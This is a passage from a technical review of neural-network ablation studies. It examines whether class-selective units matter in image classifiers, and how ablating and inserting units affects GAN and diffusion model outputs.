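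The type of network fits the pattern better, since selective units mattered less in early layers in every experiment on convolutional networks. Batch normalization may contribute, because Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks and Amjad and colleagues found no clear link in networks that had it. But neither difference explains the result for fc6, which is a fully connected layer with the max(0, ·) activation, like those of Amjad and colleagues, and Kanda and colleagues' descriptions of AlexNet and VGG-19 include no batch normalization.

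Noise is another possible reason why selectivity and importance appear unrelated in the late layers. If removing a unit changes the loss very little, the ranking of units by importance may be largely accidental. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in a language model with 250,880 units. The median effect of removing one was about a quarter of the smallest effect the researchers could reliably measure, and rankings from two halves of the data correlated at only 0.059. The networks in the vision experiments were much smaller, so their rankings were probably more reliable. Still, if half of the variation in measured importance were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. Such noise can weaken a correlation, but it can't explain the consistently negative correlations in the early layers and in fc6.

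The number of classes may account for more of the difference. Amjad and colleagues used datasets with ten classes, so a unit that affects only one class can change the answers for up to a tenth of the images. Kanda and colleagues used 1,000 classes, so such a unit can affect only one image in a thousand, however important it is for that class.

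## Whether selective units matter to particular classes

In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, one unit in the fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. When Zhou and colleagues set it to zero, accuracy across all classes fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. They opened their 2018 reply to the DeepMind paper with this example and argued that the two groups' results are compatible, because removing a selective unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average.

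### How an average hides a class

Every class has the same number of validation images, so the overall accuracy drop is the plain average of the class accuracy drops:

overall drop = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₃₆₅) / 365,

where *d_k* is the drop on class *k*. The 23 points lost on youth hostels lower overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the 15 points lost on bedrooms lower it by another 0.04. Even a unit whose removal took one class from 100% to 0% would cost only 0.27 points overall.With ten classes, a 23-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by an easily visible 2.3 points. Morcos and colleagues used ten-class datasets for two of their three networks, and there too they found that selective units mattered no more than the others, or less. A large number of classes can't explain those results. The reply covers only networks with 365 or 1,000 classes.

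The average also doesn't lose any of the damage. Consider two imaginary units in the scene network:

| Unit removed | Drop on the worst class | Drop on each other class | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves one class | 73 points | 0 | 0.2 points |
| Serves all classes a little | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Removing either unit causes the same number of extra mistakes, so overall accuracy is a fair measure of the total damage but doesn't show what a unit is for. The total may be enough for someone who wants to make the network smaller, but someone who wants to know how it recognizes bedrooms needs the accuracy drop for each class.

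Setting the bed unit to zero may lower accuracy on bedrooms partly because it falsely signals that there is no bed. Setting the unit to its mean instead would barely change this, because a unit that is inactive on most images has a mean close to zero.

### The worst class for each unit

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on ImageNet and on the Places collection of scene photographs, then removed units one at a time. For each unit, they recorded the largest drop in accuracy on any single class. In the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes, this drop reached 50 points for one unit and exceeded 10 points for more than half of the units, although overall accuracy hardly changed.

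The classes damaged by removing a unit are often related to what it responds to. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered performance on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". In an AlexNet trained on objects, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most for classifying ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Removing a wheel unit damaged classes in which wheels are an important part of the object.

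These are selected examples, and the largest of several hundred drops can be misleading. Removing a unit disturbs the network slightly, and some images near the border between two classes change sides by chance. In a few classes, several such images will happen to change in the same direction, and a search for the most affected class will select those classes.

The size of this effect depends on the number of images per class. Zhou and colleagues report 50 validation images per class for ImageNet, so one image changes class accuracy by 2 percentage points and a 10-point drop corresponds to five images. For Places, they report 200 images per class and Bau and colleagues later reported 100, so one image changes accuracy by half a point or one point, respectively.

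Suppose that removing a unit has no real effect on any class, but that in every class 2% of the images, on average, go from right to wrong and another 2% go from wrong to right. With *n* images per class, the change in a class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(0.04/*n*), and chance alone produces a sizeable worst class:

| Images per class | Number of classes | Standard deviation of one class drop | Expected largest drop |
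|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 365 | 1.4 points | about 4 points |
| 100 | 365 | 2.0 points | about 6 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2.8 points | about 9 points |

The 2% is only an assumption, and a unit that disturbs more images would produce larger chance drops. On these figures, a 10-point drop would mean little in the ImageNet network but would probably be real, though inflated, in the scene network. Drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to be due to chance, and chance would not explain why removing a bed unit affects youth hostels and bedrooms in particular.

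A simple remedy is to choose the class with the largest drop on half of the images and measure its drop on the other half. The reply does not describe such a split.

### Selectivity and damage to one class

The most direct answer to Morcos and colleagues is a pair of correlations. Zhou and colleagues compared each unit's class selectivity with the overall accuracy drop and with the drop on its worst class. The signs of their results are easy to misread because they write drops as negative numbers, so that a loss of 15 points is −15:

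| Compared with class selectivity | Sign of the correlation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy drop | Positive | Removing more selective units does less damage overall |
| Drop on the worst class | Negative | Removing more selective units does more damage to one class |

The same pattern held for class correlation, the correlation between a unit's activation and the probability the network gives to a class. It also held for concept alignment, but the link with damage to the worst class was weaker. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that units aligned with a concept each contribute to many classes. For example, a unit that detects beds helps the network recognize bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so none of these classes depends on it completely. A larger filter L1 norm was associated with greater damage on both measures.

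Part of the link between selectivity and damage to one class follows almost automatically from how the two are measured, because zeroing a unit that is active on only one class can't damage the others. The correlation therefore shows that zeroing a unit damages the classes it is active on, but not that selective units contribute more to the network overall.

Depth may also contribute to the correlations, which pool units from all layers of the AlexNet. If removing units in the later, more selective layers also tends to do more damage to single classes, pooling alone could produce a link between selectivity and damage. Including dead units also strengthens this link.

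### Predicting which class will suffer

A further experiment avoids the pooling problem and most of the worry about chance. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets on scenes from different random starting weights and studied only the fifth convolutional layer. For every unit, they noted which class lost the most accuracy when they removed it. They then used logistic regression to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, training on the units of three networks and testing on those of the other two. They repeated this with class correlation and with the unit's alignment with each visual concept.

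| Used for the prediction | Worst class predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Concept alignment | 38.67% |
| Class correlation | 38.28% |
| Class selectivity | 38.08% |
| All three combined | 39.06% |

Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. If the worst class were usually due to noise, it could not be predicted this well from what a unit responds to, especially in networks that weren't used to fit the predictor. This is the best evidence in the reply that the class damage is real and systematic.

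The differences between the attributes, however, are too small to be meaningful. The two test networks together have 512 such units, so the four percentages correspond to 198, 196, 195 and 200 correct predictions. Zhou and colleagues note that concept alignment did better than the other two attributes, but it led by only two or three correct predictions.

They also give no baseline for how often the same classes are worst affected. Some classes may be fragile whichever unit is removed, and a predictor could score above 0.3% just by naming those. On the other hand, the test is strict because it counts near misses as failures. If the predictor names "bedroom" for a bed unit and the worst-affected class is "youth hostel", the prediction counts as wrong.

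Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class most damaged by ablating a unit is not always the one that activates it most strongly. This is to be expected, because the network may have other evidence for that class. A bedroom may also contain a wardrobe, a lamp and curtains, so the network can often recognize it without a unit that detects beds. A class with fewer other clues can lose more accuracy even if it activates the unit less.

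### Removing random directions instead

To check that such damage is specific to units, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, one mixture at a time, in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and in the last stage of ResNet18. Removing a single unit did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random mixture. Units also mattered more to overall accuracy, but the difference was so small that Zhou and colleagues enlarged the graph's scale a thousand times to show it.

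This control deals with much of the problem of chance. The random directions go through the same images and the same search for the worst of hundreds of classes, so chance inflates their drops too, and the gap between units and mixtures must have another cause. The control also keeps the amount of removed activation equal on average. A rotation preserves the length of the activation vector, so for any image

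Σ *a_j*² = Σ (**r***_j* · **a**)²,

where the *a_j* are the activations of the units and the **r***_j* are the rotated directions.

The rotation does change how that amount is spread over the pictures. Removing the bed unit takes a lot away from pictures with beds and nothing from the others, while removing a random mixture takes a moderate amount from nearly every picture. The experiment shows that the network's units concentrate information about particular classes much more than random directions do. Zeroing a mixture can also leave negative values where the later layers normally receive only zeros and positive numbers. If this happened, it exaggerated the damage from removing random directions, and the true gap is wider than the measured one.

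The control also doesn't correct the figure for any one unit, so some of the 23 points lost on youth hostels may still be due to chance. It compares units with mixtures, not selective units with unselective ones. Removing a direction chosen to separate bedrooms from all other scenes might reduce accuracy on bedrooms more than removing any single unit.

### Networks that spread the risk

How much a class depends on one unit varies with how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of the scene AlexNet, its overall accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single unit caused smaller accuracy drops on the worst-affected classes in every layer.

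Dropout had a stronger effect. The original network already used it in two fully connected layers. When the researchers also silenced a random half of the feature maps in the fifth convolutional layer at each training step, the accuracy drops on the worst-affected classes became much smaller in that layer but larger in the layer before it. Training had apparently shifted some of the dependence on single units to the earlier layer, where dropout was not applied. Overall accuracy was 2% lower.

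Network Dissection helps to tell whether the network with extra dropout had copied its units or mixed their information. Copies of a bed unit would still match beds, so copying alone should not reduce the number of interpretable units. That number fell sharply, which suggests mixing was at least part of the change.

### Whether other classes gain

According to Leavitt and Morcos, the reply found that gains in other classes can often offset the losses and leave overall accuracy unaffected. The data support this only weakly. Zhou and colleagues found that a few classes improved when they removed a unit, but the gains were slight and the classes had no meaningful connection to what the unit responded to. Some such gains are certain to appear by chance, for the same reason that some losses are.

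Removing the bed unit lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which is a net loss of 73 points summed over the 365 classes. Because the two accuracies are rounded, the true sum could be from about 37 to 110. Youth hostels and bedrooms together lost 38 points, so losses in the other 363 classes roughly balanced or exceeded gains. Overall accuracy barely moved because two classes out of 365 carry so little weight, and no compensating gains in other classes are needed to explain it.

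Removing a unit can still produce real gains on other classes. If the network mistakes some hotel rooms for bedrooms, removing a unit that raises the "bedroom" score may correct those mistakes. Kanda and colleagues reported gains on other classes, but for units whose deletion had reduced the total loss, so the improvements from deleting those units had to outweigh the harms.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

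Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search to test how groups of units support a class. For each class, they removed the unit whose loss lowered accuracy most, then repeated the search in the damaged network. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Since the average class started at about 50% accuracy, most of the network's success on it depended on ten of the layer's 256 units. Removing random sets of units made almost no difference.

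Unlike a single ranking of the units, the search can find a backup unit that becomes important only after another is removed. But at every step it picks the unit whose removal does the most harm, out of some 250 candidates, apparently using the same images that supply the final score. Each choice therefore partly reflects chance, and that chance effect is included in the measured damage. The random sets were not selected this way, so the contrast with them is exaggerated.

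Bau and colleagues removed this weakness in 2020. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 scene classes. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced performance on that class in the training images. They then removed the top units together and tested the network on validation images, so that luck in the ranking couldn't carry over to the results.

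Their measure also differs from that of the 2018 reply. They score a class by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to pictures of the class and to all other pictures, so guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the results were:

| Units left in the layer | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
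| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the network almost never labels another scene a ski resort, it recognizes about 63% of ski resorts when its score is 81.4%, 28% when its score is 64.0%, and only 7% when its score is 53.5%. Removing 4 of the 512 units therefore made it miss more than half of the ski resorts it had recognized, and removing 20 made it miss nearly all of them.

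The last row of the table shows that the 20 units, besides being necessary to the trained network, are almost enough to recognize ski resorts with the rest of the layer silenced. Removing the 20 units alone couldn't show this. The network could barely recognize other scenes by then, so other classes were also less likely to outscore ski resorts. That would make ski resorts easier to recognize, but it would also produce false positives, which balanced accuracy penalizes.

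The result for ski resorts is typical. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for each of the 365 classes, with a different set of 20 units each time. Removing those 20 units left an average balanced accuracy of 53.0%. Removing the other 492 instead lowered balanced accuracy by an average of only 3.6%. For some classes, removing the least important units improved accuracy.

However, the 20 units also matter to classes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 points, and misclassifying every ski resort image would account for at most 0.27 of that. More than half of the loss therefore came from other classes, though it was spread over so many that the average class lost little accuracy.

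Bau and colleagues also examined these units during adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but make the network misclassify it. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. Activation fell in the units that detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in detectors for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the picture. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the true class and to the false one. This supports the ablation results without setting any unit to an artificial value, but the evidence is less direct because an attack changes many units at once.

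### Important units and interpretable units

The four units that mattered most to the ski resort class matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose these units because removing them did the most damage, and looked at their labels afterwards, so the experiment did not test whether interpretable units matter most. The damage is strong evidence that the network relies on a few units for each class, and it would be equally strong evidence if none of those units had a recognizable meaning.

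They did compare importance with interpretability across the whole layer. For each unit, they counted how many classes had it among their four most important units. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average is just under three classes per unit. Units important to many classes matched visual concepts best, as measured by IoU, while units important to one class or none matched them less well.

One likely reason is that the most reusable information in a scene is about objects. Trees help to identify parks, orchards and ski resorts, and to rule out offices. When many classes depend on a unit, training pushes its weights towards whatever those classes have in common, which will often be an object with a name. A unit that matters only for ski resorts isn't constrained in this way, so it can respond to any mixture of snow, lift cables and bright jackets that works.

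The measurement method favours the same result. Bau and colleagues did not include whole scenes among their concepts, so a perfect ski resort detector would get a low IoU. Units that do almost nothing are important to no class and may match no concept, so they also lower the average at the bottom of the scale.

This helps explain the weaker correlation for concept alignment in the 2018 reply. The worst-class measure gives more weight to a unit that one class depends on heavily, so a tree detector that moderately helps thirty classes will not stand out.

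### Choosing units by what they respond to

To test whether selective units matter to their classes, an experimenter has to choose the units by their responses before measuring the damage from silencing them. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports such a test on face-selective units. The researchers silenced groups of these units across the layers of a network and found that stronger activation of the units went with larger recognition deficits, with a correlation of −0.61 (the sign is negative because deficits are losses). The correlation was −0.54 when they silenced only the most selective 1% of units in each layer, and −0.60 when they silenced face-selective units in a single layer.

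A correlation of that size leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained, but it shows that units' responses can predict the damage from removing them as a group. The same researchers silenced face-selective units in the first five layers and measured activity in the sixth. The sixth layer's response to faces fell strongly compared with its response to other categories. Some of the damage from removing a selective unit can therefore come from weakening similar units in later layers.

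Hayne and colleagues divided the units of each layer by their selectivity for a given class, then divided each of those sets by average activation, which produced 16 groups of equal size. They set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested AlexNet on 50 classes, and VGG16, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 on 8.

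In all four networks, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG16, most other groups had little effect, including those that were just as selective but less active. More groups mattered in the other two networks. The damage also varied greatly by class. In AlexNet, removing the most selective and active group in the third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while no removal pushed "junco", a small bird, down by more than 60.

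Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only a weak link between selectivity and performance because they ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixes very active units with nearly silent ones. For example, a unit that responds to one cat picture in ten and nothing else is selective but nearly silent.

Setting a very active unit to zero, however, is a larger disturbance than setting a quiet one to zero, so it may do more damage regardless of what information the unit carries. Random changes of the same size, like those Kousar and Zia later used, would show whether the damage comes from the size of the disturbance or the loss of information, but Hayne and colleagues had no such control. They also scored each removal only on the class they had used to form the groups, so their figures can't show how much of the damage was specific to that class.

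## What removing units from an image generator shows

Ablating a unit in an image generator changes the picture, so the experimenter can see which object has gone and what has replaced it, whereas ablating a unit in a classifier changes the network's answers. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, used this to test whether units that match trees, doors or windows help to draw them. Some of the team had also worked on Network Dissection and on the reply to the DeepMind paper.

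Their generators were Progressive GANs, a design that Karras and others published in 2018. Each generator was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. Most of the interventions were in layer4, which has 512 units. Each unit outputs an 8-by-8 grid of activations, so one position in the grid corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel block of the final 256-by-256 image.

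### Matching units to generated objects

The generator's first layers turn random numbers *z* into one layer's activations, **r** = *h*(*z*), and the remaining layers turn those activations into the picture, **x** = *f*(**r**). The picture depends on *z* only through **r**, so **r** must contain all the information about any tree in the picture. Bau and colleagues therefore asked how the layer encodes the tree, and in particular whether a small group of units controls it while the others have little influence.

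The researchers first applied a version of Network Dissection to generated pictures. A segmentation network labeled the pixels, using 336 kinds of object, 29 parts and 25 materials, and each unit got an IoU score for every object. The researchers chose the activation threshold that maximized *I*/*H*, rather than using a fixed one. For trees, for example, *I* is the mutual information between whether the unit is above the threshold at a pixel and whether that pixel shows a tree, and *H* is the joint entropy of the two.

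One unit in a dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a living room generator, 65 units in layer4 matched sofas. Units that match objects are most common in the middle of a generator. The first layer has almost none, and most units from the tenth layer on match materials, edges and colours. In the classifiers that the same group studied, object units were most common in the last convolutional layer.

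Generators that made more realistic pictures also had more matching units. Giving the discriminator statistics about whole batches of pictures improved the generated pictures and raised the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit by more than 40%. Normalizing the activations at each pixel raised the number of matching units by a further 19%. This comparison covers only three versions of one design, so it is weak evidence that such units help a generator, but it gives no sign that they harm it.

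### Forcing units off and on

A unit can match trees without helping to draw them, for example if the unit and the tree both depend on the same earlier activations. To test for an effect, Bau and colleagues choose a set of units *U* and force their activations to a constant at some or all positions, leaving the rest of the layer as it was. For ablation the constant is zero. For insertion it is **k**, which holds each unit's average activation at places where the object appears. The two altered pictures are

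**x**_off = *f*(**0**, **r**_rest) and **x**_on = *f*(**k**, **r**_rest).

The average causal effect of the set *U* on an object *c* is the difference in how much of the object the two pictures contain:

δ = E[*s_c*(**x**_on)] − E[*s_c*(**x**_off)],

where *s_c* is 1 at every pixel that the segmentation network labels as the object and 0 elsewhere. The average E runs over random inputs and positions. The researchers also divide by the object's normal frequency, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

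Suppose that trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, and consider two imaginary sets of units:

| Set | Tree pixels, units off | Tree pixels, normal | Tree pixels, units on | Difference | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 16% | 12 points | 1.2 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 22% | 12 points | 1.2 |

The two sets have the same average causal effect, but ablating set A removes 60% of the tree pixels and ablating set B removes none. Set B can add trees, yet the generator doesn't need it for the trees it normally draws. Because the average causal effect combines both effects, it is not enough to show that a generator needs a set of units. For ablations, Bau and colleagues report the share of the object's pixels that disappears, which distinguishes the two sets.

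### Searching for the best set

There are far too many sets of 20 units to test them all, so Bau and colleagues give every unit *u* a weight *α_u* between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly they ablate or insert it. Partial ablation changes the unit's activation *r_u* to (1 − *α_u*)*r_u*, and partial insertion changes it to *α_u k_u* + (1 − *α_u*)*r_u*. With a weight of 0.25, ablation leaves three quarters of the activation, and insertion moves it a quarter of the way towards *k_u*.

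Because the picture changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust all 512 of them together. It looks for the weights that minimize

−δ_α + λ‖**α**‖₂,

where δ_α is the average causal effect of the partial interventions, ‖**α**‖₂ is the length of the vector of weights, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes that length. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the unit with the best match has a weight of 1. For rare objects, most positions are uninformative, since a door never appears in most parts of the sky. Half of the positions used in the search therefore contain the object, and the other half are places where it would appear if every unit in the layer took the value in **k**. At the end, the researchers keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero.

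They fixed the number of units at 20 to compare objects and generators on equal terms, so it doesn't measure how many units an object needs. The penalty doesn't determine that either. It mainly shrinks large weights and has little effect on small ones, so many units can keep a small weight until the cut-off removes them.

### Objects that disappear and objects that stay

In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units for each kind of object removed most of the people, curtains and windows from 1,000 random pictures. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some scenes they only shrank or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings.

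Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how far the generator has learned to treat an object as optional. Their examples are chairs, which help define a conference room, and windows, which building codes require in bedrooms. The chair example is plausible. If every training photograph shows chairs, the generator never has to distinguish rooms with and without them, so it may have no units that switch chairs on and off. The window example is less convincing, because a bedroom can have a window that the photograph doesn't show.

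Redundancy could explain the same results. In the living room generator, removing 20 of the 65 sofa units would leave 45 in place. Chairs and tables fill much of a conference room and may also have more than 20 units each. If redundancy is the explanation, removing 60 or 100 chair units should erase the chairs and leave the rest of the room intact. If the generator has no separate control for chairs, the whole room should break down before the chairs disappear. Bau and colleagues removed increasing numbers of tree units from a generator of church pictures, and the trees dwindled while the buildings remained.

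### Trees and the walls behind them

These experiments used units found by searching for large effects, so they can't show whether a unit's match with an object predicts what removing it does. The tree experiment in the 2020 study tests this. Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer4 of a church generator by how well they matched trees, without considering their effects, and set the top 20 to zero. Tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 random pictures, while other objects such as buildings did not change.

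These 20 units make up only 4% of the layer, so they matter far more to trees than their share of the layer would suggest. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the generator can also draw trees without them. The same study found a similar limit for a single unit that matched parts of windows in a kitchen generator. The unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows when the unit was inactive.

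Where trees had covered part of a church, the altered pictures showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator had computed more of the building than the original picture showed, and that it had learned a structured model of the scene rather than a flat pattern of pixels.

Setting the tree units to zero leaves the activations of the other 492 units unchanged, so the new wall must come from those activations and the weights of later layers. However, the generator may not have represented that piece of wall before the ablation, because later convolutional layers combine neighbouring positions and could extend the visible part of the building into the gap. An experimenter could test this by replacing the other units' activations at the covered position with those from a different church. If the revealed windows changed to match the other church, that position already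 held information about them.

### Doors in walls but not in the sky

Insertion tests whether a set of units is enough to produce an object. In the 2018 experiments, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their typical door values at a single position in pictures of churches. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, and its orientation, size, material and style suited that building. Insertion worked especially well where there was already a window. An existing door sometimes just became larger. No door appeared in the sky or on trees.

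Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each feature map in the later layers, relative to that map's average size, to find out where the door signal was lost. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, it was larger when the insertion was on or near a building than near trees or sky, so the later layers amplify the signal by different amounts depending on its surroundings. They could not say how the later layers suppress it.

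The 20 units evidently signal that a door belongs at this position, not what it looks like, since identical activations lead to different doors in different buildings. The later layers determine the door's appearance from the surroundings. Activating the units is therefore enough to produce a door only where a door fits the rest of the picture.

It is less certain that the generator has learned a rule against doors in the sky. Setting twenty door units to full strength in the middle of the sky gives later layers a combination of activations they probably never received in training, and they may fail to draw a door simply because the input is so unusual. Ablating tree units is less likely to produce such an unusual input, because those units presumably have low activations wherever a normal picture has no trees.

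### Repairing faulty pictures

Some units were associated with visible faults, known as artifacts. For each unit, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated it most, and they marked the units whose pictures had obvious faults. They found 20 such units among the 512 in layer4 in about ten minutes, then set those 20 to zero.

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with photographs using the features that a trained classifier computes from them. If these features have means **μ**_g and **μ**_p and covariance matrices Σ_g and Σ_p for the generated pictures and the photographs, then

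FID = |**μ**_g − **μ**_p|² + tr(Σ_g + Σ_p − 2(Σ_g Σ_p)^½).

A lower value means that the generated pictures are more like photographs. The researchers also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether each altered picture looked more realistic than the original. A later summary of the work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, gives different figures for what it describes as the same test:

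| Measure | 2018 paper | 2019 summary |
|---|---|---|
| FID of the original pictures | 43.16 | 52.87 |
| FID without the 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 32.11 |
| FID without 20 random units | 43.17 | 52.27 |
| Preference for pictures without the artifact units | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| Preference for pictures without the random units | 49.9% | 50.8% |

The summary doesn't explain the differences, but the improvement is similar in both versions. The FID fell by 37% in one and 39% in the other, while removing random units made almost no difference.

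These figures apply to 10,000 pictures chosen because the artifact units were highly active in them. The repair therefore works where the faults are likely to be worst, but the improvement over all pictures is probably smaller. The choice of pictures also affects the comparison with random units, which may not have been especially active in them, so setting those units to zero may have caused a smaller disturbance. But a larger disturbance would normally make pictures worse, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

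An automatic method found many of the same units. For each unit, Bau and colleagues took the 10,000 pictures that activated it most, out of 200,000, and calculated their FID. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had marked. Two random sets of 20 units would share fewer than one on average.

The researchers showed that particular units make a network's output worse, which the DeepMind correlations could not show. But they chose these units for their association with faults, so the result doesn't suggest that units matching objects are harmful. It also doesn't show that the artifact units are useless in pictures where they are less active.

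### How this evidence differs from a drop in accuracy

A classifier's average accuracy can hide a large loss on one class. With a generator, researchers measure the objects in the images it produces. They can see, for example, that trees have shrunk by half, where they have shrunk, and whether the buildings have changed. They can also detect partial losses. A classifier may give the same answer after losing one of two duplicate units, while a generator that adds up the signals of two tree units might draw a smaller tree after losing one. Redundancy can still hide an effect if either unit is enough to produce a full-sized tree.

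Another advantage is that researchers can force units on to insert a door, which leaves the rest of the layer intact. To test whether 20 units were sufficient for recognizing ski resorts, they had to silence every other unit in the layer.

Setting a unit to zero can send a false signal, which distorts the measurement in a classifier. In a generator, researchers want to measure the effect of that signal, to see whether the network stops drawing a tree when the tree units signal that there is none. The fall in tree pixels therefore measures how much the units control the drawing of trees, not how much information about trees only they carry.

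These experiments don't show whether selective units matter more than unselective ones, which is what Morcos and colleagues asked. Bau and colleagues compared chosen units with random ones only for the artifacts, and did not rank all the units by selectivity and by how much their removal damaged the pictures. They intervened on sets of units because, as they note, objects tend to depend on more than one. The results are therefore evidence about small groups of tree units or door units, and don't show that any single unit is necessary for an object.

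Every figure about objects also depends on a segmentation network that is far from perfect. Bau and colleagues report that the one used in 2020 had a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects. The percentage of trees that disappears is still correct if the network misses the same share of trees before and after an ablation. But if it misses small or blurred trees more often, an ablation that shrinks trees will seem to remove more of them than it does.

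Distorted pictures cause further errors. The segmentation network misread unrealistic pictures from an older type of bedroom generator, so some units were wrongly labelled as matching sky, ground and buildings. These labels disappeared when the researchers left out units whose pictures had an FID of 55 or more. The labels were more reliable in a Progressive GAN of living rooms. People gave consistent descriptions of 201 of its 512 units, and the automatic method confidently labelled 154 of those. Most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. The method missed some units because it had no label for what they drew, such as the white bars along the top and bottom of some pictures.

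### Styles and objects in diffusion models

Researchers have since tried similar experiments on diffusion models, the most prevalent way of generating images from text according to *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026). A diffusion model starts from random noise and uses the same network to remove a little of it at each of many steps. Ablating a unit therefore changes every step instead of a single pass through the network. A written prompt guides the process through cross-attention layers, which combine information from the words with the unfinished image.

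Researchers usually remove units from an image generator to stop it from producing something, such as an artist's style or a copyrighted picture. *ConceptPrune* (2024), for example, removed what it calls skilled neurons from the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used model, to erase styles and objects.

Mansi and colleagues set small groups of "concept neurons" to zero in the same model. These neurons are individual weights in the cross-attention layers, so they are much smaller units than the feature maps in a GAN. The researchers chose the weights that most affected how well a picture matched its prompt. Zeroing 23 of them removed Van Gogh's style but also spoiled pictures of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic man. Zeroing 14 weights for "dog" did not stop the model from drawing dogs, and Mansi and colleagues concluded that the information about dogs is spread across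 the whole network.

The two examples use a few sample pictures rather than measurements over thousands, so they don't establish that styles are generally easier to remove than objects. The failure with dogs may also be due to the small number of weights. It resembles the failure to remove chairs from conference rooms, which either spare units or the lack of a separate control could explain.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) provides a numerical comparison. Its method locates units associated with a concept and retrains them. The researchers also retrained an equal number of random units, and tried simpler interventions such as setting weights to zero. Higher scores are better in both columns, and the second measures how well pictures fit 200 ordinary prompts:

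| Intervention | Erasure score | Fit to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the located units | 96.83 | 24.57 |
| Retraining random units | 67.11 | 25.09 |
| Setting weights to zero | 87.50 | 21.47 |
| Replacing outputs | 83.33 | 17.45 |

The choice of units clearly matters, but retraining random units still gave a fairly high erasure score. Retraining can change what a unit does, so erasing a concept this way is poor evidence that the unit was originally responsible for it. Setting weights to zero, which is closer to the GAN experiments, erased most of the concept but made other pictures match their prompts less well. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) attributes this kind of side effect to polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and argues that locating neurons is therefore not precise enough for removing a concept.

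Controls have improved since the GAN experiments, which used only one set of 20 random units and so could show only that one arbitrary choice had little effect. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) compares removing channels that respond to visual illusions with removing 500 random sets of 140 channels each. Researchers can use the 500 results to estimate how often a random set would have as large an effect as the chosen channels.

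### Copied pictures that come back

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training picture almost exactly, whatever random noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched the cross-attention layers for the neurons responsible. For each prompt, they switched off neurons with unusual activations until the signs of copying disappeared. They then switched each one back on by itself and counted it as responsible only if copying returned. This often left a few neurons, and sometimes only one.

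Hintersdorf and colleagues proposed that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out, much as door units in a GAN cause later layers to draw a door. They did not claim that one neuron stores a whole picture. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) went further and concluded from a related experiment that memorized pictures depend on a small, shared group of neurons, which the researchers could find and remove.

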